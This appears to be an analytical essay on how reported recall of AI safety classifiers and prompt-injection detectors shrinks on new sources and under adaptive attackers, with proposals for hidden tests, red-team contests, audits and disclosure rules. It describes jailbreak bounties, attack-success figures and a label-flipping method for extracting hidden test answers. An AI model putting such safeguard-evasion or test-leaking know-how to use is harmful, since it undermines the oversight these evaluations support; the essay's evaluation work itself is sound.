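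The choice of scale matters a lot for a detector with a high score. The next table applies the smallest and largest falls on each scale to a detector with a reported accuracy of 97%.

| Scale | After the smallest fall | After the largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 95.8% | 71.6% |
| Error ratio | 96.6% | Impossible (an error rate of 124%) |
| Log-odds | 96.5% | 39% |

Error ratios are also sensitive to rounding. An accuracy that rounds to 99.5% could mean an error rate anywhere from 0.45% to 0.55%, so the factor of 41 could be between 37 and 46. Log-odds are somewhat sensitive to rounding too, but the calculations below use them because they never produce an accuracy below 0% or above 100%.

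### Averaging the gaps

If the gap varies, the obvious next step is to average it over many studies. A random-effects meta-analysis does this without assuming that every study estimates the same gap. It treats each observed gap as a sum:

observed gap = average gap + this study's true departure from the average + sampling error

The variance of the true departures is called τ². The example below treats each of Fomin's six datasets with official test sets as a separate study. These are the four above plus qualifire (a fall of 1.87 in log-odds) and enron (a fall of 3.26). All six come from one detector design, so the example is only an illustration and far from a real meta-analysis of safety classifiers.

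1. Calculate the sampling variance of each gap. For an accuracy p measured on n items, the variance of the log-odds is about 1 / (np(1 − p)), and the variance of a gap is the sum of this quantity for its two scores. The standard error is 0.25 for deepset, with its 116 official test prompts, and 0.09 for mosscap.
2. Estimate τ². The six gaps have a variance of 2.23. Sampling error explains only 0.02 of that on average, which leaves a τ² of 2.21 and a standard deviation, τ, of 1.49.
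3. Average the gaps, weighting each by 1 / (its sampling variance + τ²). Because τ² is so large, the weights are nearly equal. The average fall is 1.96, with a standard error (SE) of 0.61.
4. Calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the gap for one new case should fall 95% of the time. With six studies, it is the average plus or minus 2.57 × √(τ² + SE²).

| | Fall in log-odds | Accuracy of a detector that scored 97% |
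|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.96 | 82% |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.40 to 3.53 | 49% to 96% |
| 95% prediction interval for a new case | −2.17 to 6.09 | 7% to 99.6% |

(A negative fall is an improvement.)

Reporting only "82% on average" would hide the most important result, which is how widely individual cases vary. Someone buying a detector will use it on one stream of traffic, so they need to know how far their own case could be from the average. More data would not narrow that range much. With 600 datasets and the same τ, the average would be known to within about 0.12, but the prediction interval would still run from 20% to 99%.

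The interval is unreliable because it assumes that the true gaps follow a bell curve, which six values are too few to check, and because it depends on the scale. In percentage points, the same calculation gives an average fall of 14 and a prediction interval from −13 to 41, which would put the detector's accuracy between 56% and an impossible 110%. Both scales give an average accuracy of 82% or 83%, but the low ends of their intervals are far apart.

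### Predicting the new score from the old one

Averaging ignores something useful, the original score. In image classification, that score can predict the new one very well. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled images, they found that a straight line fitted the results on each:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

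ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The table gives three models for each test, from the most accurate to one of the oldest methods.

| Test and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points | Errors multiplied by | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
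| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.53 |

Here the gap is nearly constant on the log-odds scale, at about 0.8 to 1.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 0.6 on ImageNet. So one discount can work across very different models, provided the old and new tests stay the same. It does not carry over to another pair of tests, even when the same researchers built both new tests with the same care. For a model that scores 97% on the old test, the CIFAR-10 line predicts 91% on the new one and the ImageNet line predicts 87% or 88%, though no ImageNet model in the study scored as high as 97%.

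*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to more than 3,000 models and many kinds of new data. It used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve and stretches the ends much as log-odds do. The line explained 99.7% of the variation in new scores for 1,060 models on another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

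The line failed for tumour detection in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on slides from the new hospital. The results for safety classifiers look much more like this. In the 2021 deepfake contest, the correlation between contest scores and scores on Meta's data was 0.07. For nine of the guard models that Young tested, the correlation between recall on public prompts and recall on new ones is about 0.5, using the midpoints of the recall ranges calculated earlier. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

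Sometimes accuracy on new data even falls as accuracy on familiar data rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of tumour detectors for one to ten passes through the data. Longer training tended to raise accuracy on data from familiar hospitals and lower it on data from a new one. They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets, including one made up of research abstracts. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models, such as fully trained ones with different designs. A developer who keeps whichever version does best on familiar data could therefore discard the one that would do best in use.

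The most relevant evidence comes from toxicity detection. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 language models to detect toxic comments and tested them on about 53,000 comments with a different mix of identity groups. Models that were more accurate on data like their training data tended to be more accurate on the full test set too. But the researchers could pick out 25,000 of the test comments on which those models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies.

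The researchers searched for comments that gave a negative correlation, so it is less surprising that they found some. However, they also tested the selection on models not used in the search, and random selections of comments kept the positive correlation. Selecting the comments that models most often got wrong gave a weak correlation, not a negative one, so hard or mislabelled items don't fully explain the result. If a platform's traffic resembled those 25,000 comments, ranking models by their performance on familiar data would mislead it.

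A likely cause is that the models relied on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks showing a strong linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy lack the changes in shortcuts that harm accuracy. If so, the reassuring results come from data that could not have revealed the problem. Safety data seem especially likely to contain harmful shortcuts, because the source of a prompt often gives away its label.

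Wrong labels can make this worse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 satellite-image classifiers on data with a built-in shortcut. With correct labels, accuracy on old and new data rose together. When many labels were randomly wrong and the models were trained until they fitted every one, the correlation turned negative, and in a simpler simulation more data lowered accuracy on the new data. The correlation stayed positive when training stopped earlier. Safety datasets have disputed labels, but a lightly fine-tuned guard model may never memorise them, so it's unclear how far this applies.

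Even where a line relates accuracy on the original data to accuracy on new data, using it to estimate the new accuracy requires labels for some of the new data, as Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. They propose estimating accuracy from how often different models agree on the unlabelled data instead. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared this method with nine others on 29 datasets and 1,444 models. Most methods ranked models well on artificially corrupted images, but on toxic comments the rank correlations between predicted and actual performance ranged from −0.85 to 0.82.

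The agreement method got the 0.82, but it scored −0.64 on the tumour slides from a new hospital. An operator without labels can't tell which case applies. I also expect agreement to be less informative about recall when harmful items are rare, because nearly all the agreement is then about harmless ones.

### A discount that depends on the evidence

No single discount fits these results, but a range can depend on what kind of test the developer ran. Take a detector that claims 97% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The ranges below rest on these assumptions:

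- The test had thousands of harmful items and little overlap with the training data, so reuse and contamination added less than a point.
- The operator resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1% on its own harmless traffic.
- The operator's traffic differs from the developer's training data about as much as Fomin's datasets differ from one another.
- Falls in recall are about as large, in log-odds, as the falls in accuracy in those six pairs.
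- If the developer tested on new sources, 97% is the average over several of them, and recall varies between sources as much as it did for Fomin's Llama probe on its six attack-only datasets (43% to 99%).
- Adaptive attackers lower the log-odds of recall by between 0 and 2.2, and this fall adds to the others.

The figures for adaptive attackers come from the LLMail-Inject email contest. The newer text classifier's recall fell by 0.8 in log-odds between rounds, while the probes' recall rose. The 2.2 figure comes from SecAlign, which stopped over 95% of attacks on earlier benchmarks but 68% of those from the contest. This is the weakest assumption, because SecAlign is a hardened language model, not a classifier, and the drop in its success rate probably includes some source gap.

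| Test behind the 97% claim | Recall on a new source, no adaptation | Recall per attempt, attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 39% to 97%, middle estimate 82% | 7% to 97% |
| Several sources absent from training | 84% to over 99%, middle estimate 97% | 38% to over 99% |
| Adaptive attacks on new sources | Probably 97% or higher | About 97%, against attackers like those in the test |

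For a same-source test, the discount is about 15 points, but it could be under one point or nearly 60. These are ranges of observed cases, not 95% intervals, and a new case could fall outside them. As a rough check, the recall figures derived from Young's test imply log-odds falls of about 0 to 3.0, which largely overlap the range of 0.15 to 3.94 used here.

A test on new sources removes the average discount but leaves a lot of variation, because the next source may be much harder than the last few. An adaptive test removes most of the remaining discount. Even if the classifier has 97% recall per attempt, though, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred.

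An operator who keeps the developer's threshold may get more false alarms instead. Fomin's false positive rate on Enron emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, and the same change in log-odds would raise a 1% rate to 21%.

The assumed test size matters more than it seems to. If the test had only 300 harmful items and the developer picked the best of 20 equally good versions, that choice could inflate recall by up to about two points. At the full two points, true recall on familiar sources would be 95%, and the average source gap would lower it to 73% instead of 82%.

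*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives an upper limit on this kind of inflation. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created, and count the bits the expert would need to rebuild the model. A short description can't carry much information about the test items. For an ImageNet model with a 4.49% error rate on 50,000 images, they conclude that the true error rate is at most 7.4% to 9.5%, depending on how they count the bits.

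The formula gives only a loose limit when the test is small. With the paper's shortest description of that model, 426 bits, and a measured miss rate of 3%, the upper limit on the true miss rate is 11% for 10,000 harmful items and 69% for 300. These are worst cases, and the Kaggle results suggest that inflation is usually far smaller, but a developer with 300 harmful test items can't use this argument to rule out large inflation.

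### Objections to the ranges

Researchers are more likely to publish large gaps than small ones, so the average gap is probably too high. Suppose each of the six pairs had an unpublished counterpart with no gap. The average fall would then be half as large, and the middle estimate for a same-source claim would rise from 82% to 92%. The prediction interval would still run from 31% to over 99%, which is too wide to justify using a single number. The average could also be too low, since a company that gets a bad result on new data has a reason to keep it private.

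Hidden tests are also often just harder. Recht and colleagues attribute their own gaps mainly to slightly harder images, and Young's 145 new prompts were written to be difficult. This is a good reason not to base a discount on those figures. The concern is weaker for the six pairs used here, because each compares scores on the same dataset, though not on exactly the same prompts.

A new test can also be easier than the original. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on the "out-of-distribution" set than on the ordinary one. They suggest that the set was new only to the input classifier, and that its jailbreaks tended to damage the model's replies in ways that made them look more suspicious. Subtracting a standard discount in this case would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

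The datasets are not independent, which is a more serious problem. The six probes shared most of their training data and all read the same language model. If their gaps had a correlation of 0.3, six datasets would estimate the average about as precisely as 2.4 independent ones. Using one detector design also leaves out differences between detectors, which can be as large as the one between the Llama and Qwen probes on InjecAgent. The ranges are therefore more likely too narrow than too wide.

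Deepfake results may not carry over to text, and none of the ranges use them. The losses are similar in size. The Deepfake Detection Challenge winner lost 0.08 of AUC on celebrity face swaps and 0.27 on organic video, while Fomin's four text probes lost 0.08 to 0.17. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the best AUC on organic video was only 0.734. But a new camera or forging tool has no close equivalent in text, and rewording a prompt takes much less work than making a new video. The contests are good evidence that large source gaps exist, but they don't reliably indicate how large the gap will be for a prompt filter.

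The best objection to a fixed discount is that it penalises careful developers. Suppose one company reports 97% recall on familiar sources and another reports 90% on sources it kept out of training. Subtracting 14 points from both gives 83% and 76%, which ranks the second company lower even though it ran the harder test. The conditional ranges reverse the order, with middle estimates of 82% and 90%. The first company might still have the better detector, but it would have to test it on sources kept out of training to show that.

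## Testing rules that would replace a discount

Buyers have to guess at a discount because most developers measure recall only on data similar to their training data. Four further tests would replace most of the guesswork: a hidden test set held by a third party, a test on sources and dates absent from training, a contest with attackers who adapt, and random checks of real traffic after release. For the first three, the developer should freeze one version of the classifier and reset the threshold for each test to keep the false positive rate the same. The differences in recall between the tests, in percentage points, are then the gaps that buyers would otherwise have to guess.

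### How many items a test needs

The 3/n limit for attacks that all fail, known as the rule of three, works for harmful test items too. Suppose a classifier misses a share m of them. The chance that it catches all of n independent items is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a classifier misses none of 300 items, its miss rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items, and more if the classifier misses any.

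| Misses in the test | Items needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 780 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

A classifier's true miss rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without a miss, and at 0.01% the chance is 74%.

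The items also have to be independent, and prompts in safety tests often aren't. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 attacks 30 times, and the results for two versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 prompts then count as only about 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or 190, independent prompts, and the upper limit is about 1.5% instead of 0.1%. The rule is also useless if the developer fixes the misses and runs the same items again.

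### A hidden test set

This test measures the reuse gap, along with contamination if the items are new. To exclude the source gap, the hidden items must come from the same process as the developer's own test items. For example, the developer's prompt writers could send a random tenth of their work straight to the third party. If the third party writes its own prompts instead, the fall in recall will include some source gap.

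The third party should run the classifier itself. In the 2026 NTIRE deepfake contest, Hopf and colleagues ran the leading entries themselves because they could not rule out that some entrants had labelled the public test images by hand.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a similar service in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data owners supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores. Participation is voluntary, and capacity is very limited at first. The first three tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in video, so the service does not yet cover safety classifiers. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST also warns readers not to expect similar results on new data.

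Some developers offer a classifier only through their own servers, where they could record every test prompt. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical fix. Google and several outside partners are testing a Gemini model on confidential prompts inside a sealed computing environment that hides the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. The environment runs on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depend on cryptographic checks to show that it is sealed.

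Most of the work is writing and labelling the items. At ten minutes each, 3,000 harmful prompts would take 500 hours to write, and the third party will need new ones when the set is no longer a reliable test.

### How hidden sets wear out

Every reported score reveals a little about the hidden items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ARC Prize's organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting from reporting about 10,000 scores on 100 private tasks. If 10,000 systems could each solve 30% of such tasks and made independent mistakes, the best score would be about 18 percentage points too high through luck. The real systems varied in quality and presumably shared many mistakes, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller.

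The answers to a safety classifier's test are easier to extract because each item has only two possible labels. Someone who submits labels for 100 numbered items and gets back the exact accuracy can change one label at a time and see whether the score rises. After 101 submissions they know every answer, and with 10,000 they could learn the answers to 9,999 items. The attack doesn't work if the third party runs the classifier and the developer never sees the items, though the developer can still pick whichever of many versions scored highest by luck.

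Rounding the scores helps, but limiting submissions helps more. An exact score on 100 items has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. Rounded to the nearest five points, it has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits. Cutting 10,000 submissions to ten reduces the maximum information leaked a thousandfold. An attacker can get around rounding by starting from a submission that is one correct answer short of the next published score. Rounding is more useful with honest developers, who might otherwise keep a version because it gained a point by luck. The Ladder and Thresholdout algorithms restrict feedback further.

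The third party eventually has to replace the test items. The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for AI systems such as chatbots. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a plan to replace current prompts with reserve ones when the current ones stop distinguishing between systems or when scores approach the maximum.

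Retiring the prompts that every system handles safely works well for ranking systems but can distort an estimate of recall. The remaining prompts are harder, so scores fall even if no system has got worse. MLCommons plans to rebalance difficulty after each change, which should limit the problem. A third party that wants to estimate recall could avoid it by retiring prompts at random. It should also run a few older classifiers on each new set, because otherwise nobody can tell a better classifier from an easier test.

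Holding back part of a test set can show how much repeated use has inflated scores on the rest. The third party could split 6,000 harmful items at random, use one half for scoring and leave the other untouched for a year, then run the leading classifiers on both. At a recall of about 90%, the difference in recall between the halves has a standard error of 0.8 points, so inflation of two or three points would probably be detectable.

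AILuminate may already allow a similar check. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can take an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set, chosen at random. If that half stays the same and tuning raises a system's score by four points on that half alone, the official score will be about two points too high. MLCommons could detect this by comparing the system's scores on the two halves.

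### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check the labels in a hidden test set. Readers can judge the disputed labels in Young's test of ten guard models only because the study published examples. Disagreement over labels is a large problem in safety testing. MLCommons cites an analysis in which evaluators' disagreement over particular items accounted for 44% to 61% of the variance in measurements.

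A third party can ease this problem by publishing a random sample of its items. If outside experts check 200 of 3,000 labels and find no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%, but the published 7% of the set can't be reused for testing. Cioppa and colleagues describe a more open design, the sealed exam. An independent party runs frozen systems on tasks that nobody has seen, then publishes all the tasks and the scoring code so that anyone can check the labels. Each exam therefore needs a new test set.

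Whoever holds the test set also gains power over the companies being tested. The holder decides what counts as harmful, and a company with a bad score can't see which items its classifier got wrong. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people best able to write test prompts often work in the industry. For instance, MLCommons plans to accept prompts from volunteers at its member organisations, so a volunteer whose employer submits a system for testing would know part of the test.

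MLCommons intends to record who wrote each prompt and why, and to publish its rules even though the prompts stay private. That would help an auditor, but a company that disputes its score would still have to trust whoever holds the records. Two test sets held by separate organisations would be a better safeguard, though they would roughly double the cost. If a classifier did well on one and badly on the other, both organisations would have a reason to check their labels.

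### Sources and dates absent from training

To measure the source gap, the developer leaves whole datasets out of training and tests on them, as in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. LODO can't detect contamination from a language model's pretraining, so the developer should also test on items that first appeared after it collected its training data.

Retraining a simple probe 17 times takes little compute, but retraining a large guard model as many times may take a lot. Testing on later items needs no retraining, but the developer has to wait for them to appear and pay people to label them.

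These tests usually have too few sources. The rule of three applies to sources as well as items, so if recall stays above 90% on all of 17 unfamiliar sources, it could still fall below 90% on up to about 16% of similar sources. Lowering that figure to 5% would take about 60 sources, and Fomin had 17 for LODO testing. The calculation also assumes that the sources are a random sample of those the classifier will be used on, and public datasets probably aren't. The result goes out of date as attackers and users change, so the developer should repeat the test on recent items every few months.

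### People who adapt their attacks

A red-team contest measures the attack gap, but its result means little unless readers know how hard participants tried. The developer should report how many people took part, how many hours they spent, how many attempts they made, and what feedback and prizes they received. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise treats the effort needed to get past safeguards as the main result.

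The rule of three also gives a rough upper limit on the rate of discoveries per hour of attack. Participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. If such discoveries came at a steady rate, that rate could still be as high as one per 1,570 hours, or just under four weeks of full-time work by ten people. Attackers learn from earlier attempts, so the true risk from a long campaign could be higher. The prototype they attacked also had a 44% refusal rate, which made it harder to beat than a usable classifier.

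Contests are expensive. Gray Swan's 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes, on top of the cost of running it. Developers can save money by reusing attacks from earlier contests, but they should choose them carefully, because a collection of attacks on weak models would make a strong one look better than it is. CAISI reports that in Gray Swan's later contest, attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. These attacks targeted AI agents, and attacks on classifiers may not transfer in the same way.

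The result also applies only to the version that people attacked. Developers usually train the next version on the successful attacks, so those attacks no longer test it properly. A major update needs at least a short new contest.

### Audits after release

Random audits of live traffic directly estimate a deployed classifier's recall, false positive rate and precision. The recall estimate includes the effect of any gap that the earlier tests missed. The main drawbacks are the time reviewers spend and the loss of user privacy, since people have to read unflagged conversations.

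Audits are weakest for rare harms. If a classifier catches all 3,000 harmful items in a test, the test shows that it misses fewer than one harmful item in 1,000. If an audit of 3,000 random unflagged items finds nothing harmful, it shows only that fewer than one unflagged item in 1,000 is harmful. When harmful items are rare, the classifier could still have missed more of them than it caught.

Toxic comments are common enough that an audit of a few thousand items can be informative. But even a huge audit would probably find no attempts to build a biological weapon, so the developer has to rely on hidden tests and red-teaming for those.

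### What existing guidance covers

None of the main guidance documents requires all four tests for a safety classifier.

| Guidance | Latest version | Does it cover classifiers? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons AILuminate | Version 1.0, with a draft jailbreak benchmark (v0.5) | Only as part of a complete AI system | No |
| UK AISI principles for safeguards | Early 2025 | Yes, alone or combined with other safeguards | No |
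| NIST AI 800-2 on benchmark evaluation | Initial public draft, January 2026 | Not specifically | No |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | Indirectly, as protections for the most advanced models | Companies choose whether to sign, but the law behind it is binding |

AILuminate comes closest to the hidden test set described here, but it grades a chatbot's answers, so a guard model can improve the score without anyone learning the guard's recall or false positive rate. MLCommons arranges with providers to send its prompts through approved channels, because thousands of harmful prompts would otherwise trigger the providers' abuse detection. If that detection is switched off for the test, the score leaves out a safeguard that ordinary users would face.

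The UK guidance fits safety classifiers best. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers say what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then collect evidence from red-teaming and fixed datasets. It also recommends using third parties and reassessing the safeguards regularly. Its summary of these steps sets no minimum number of people, hours or items. In October 2026, UK AISI was still setting out how it would develop further technical practices with industry.

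NIST's draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents includes advice on choosing tests and reporting results that could help someone evaluate a guard model. However, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and preliminary, and comments closed on 31 March.

 

In July, NAAIMES, a network of nine countries (including the UK and the US) and the European Union, built on the draft in its advice for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The advice recommends private questions to reduce contamination but does not cover safeguard testing or red-teaming.

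The EU code has the most legal weight. Developers of general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

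Several terms in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) match the gaps in classifier testing. The code expects evaluations to have "internal validity", which developers may show by using large enough samples and keeping test data out of training. It also expects "external validity", which they may show by documenting how the test differs from real use. These are only examples of acceptable evidence, so a developer could comply without running any particular test from the sequence.

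The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that developers are exempt when a model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or when they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. A guard model sold on its own, or a platform's comment filter, would probably fall outside this part of the code.

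### What a published claim should disclose

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, false positive rates, and how easily people can bypass the safeguards. It also wants separate reports for each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The evidence on reuse and source gaps suggests some additions. A published accuracy claim should state:

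- the classifier version and threshold, with recall for each kind of harm and the false positive rate at that threshold
- the number of harmful and harmless items, how many separate sources they came from, and the margin of error
- the definition of harm, who labelled the items, and how often the labellers disagreed
- which test sources and dates were absent from training, and how the developer checked for overlap
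- how many versions the developer scored on the test set before choosing this one
- the people, hours, attempts and successes in any red-team test
- which products use this version and threshold, and what the latest audit of live traffic found
- who ran and paid for each test, and which of the four tests nobody has run

Most of this would fit on a page and reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Developers are probably least used to reporting the number of versions, though recording it takes almost no effort.

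### Mandatory testing or disclosure alone

Disclosing how a classifier was tested is cheap enough to require for every classifier, including those from small companies. Buyers could then see whether a claim of 97% recall came from data similar to the training set or from a contest in which attackers adapted to the classifier. Regulators could also act on misleading claims, as the FTC did when Workado advertised a figure based on the wrong kind of text.

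Voluntary disclosure has been patchy so far. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 and found that each included useful details that the others left out. More recently, Mistral released a safety classifier called Shieldstral without giving its performance on major biosecurity tasks, according to *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* by LatchBio, a biotechnology software company. LatchBio adapted its own benchmark to test such classifiers, but outsiders can run these tests only with access to the classifier.

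A disclosure rule could fix the omissions, but it can't hide a developer's own test set from the developer, and readers still can't check how many versions the developer tried. Outside testing deals with both problems, and making it mandatory prevents companies from seeking it only when they expect a good result.

The main objections to a mandate are limited testing capacity and delay. NIST's programme can take few models, and the EU exemption for developers who can't find evaluators suggests that regulators expected a shortage. Classifiers also change quickly. Anthropic trained a new one during the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted less than three weeks. If the law had required a full contest before every update, a known weakness could have gone unfixed for longer. A sensible mandate would let developers release urgent fixes first and have them tested afterwards. Every developer could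 also end up tuning for a single official test, which is another reason to replace items and use more than one test set.

The right testing rule depends on how much harm a miss can do and whether anyone would notice it. For a comment filter, disclosure and regular audits are probably enough, because misses are common enough to measure and each one does limited damage. For a monitor meant to stop biological weapons or major cyberattacks, live audits will find almost nothing, and a single miss could be disastrous. Mandatory outside testing is justified there, even if evaluators can initially handle only the few companies with the most capable models.
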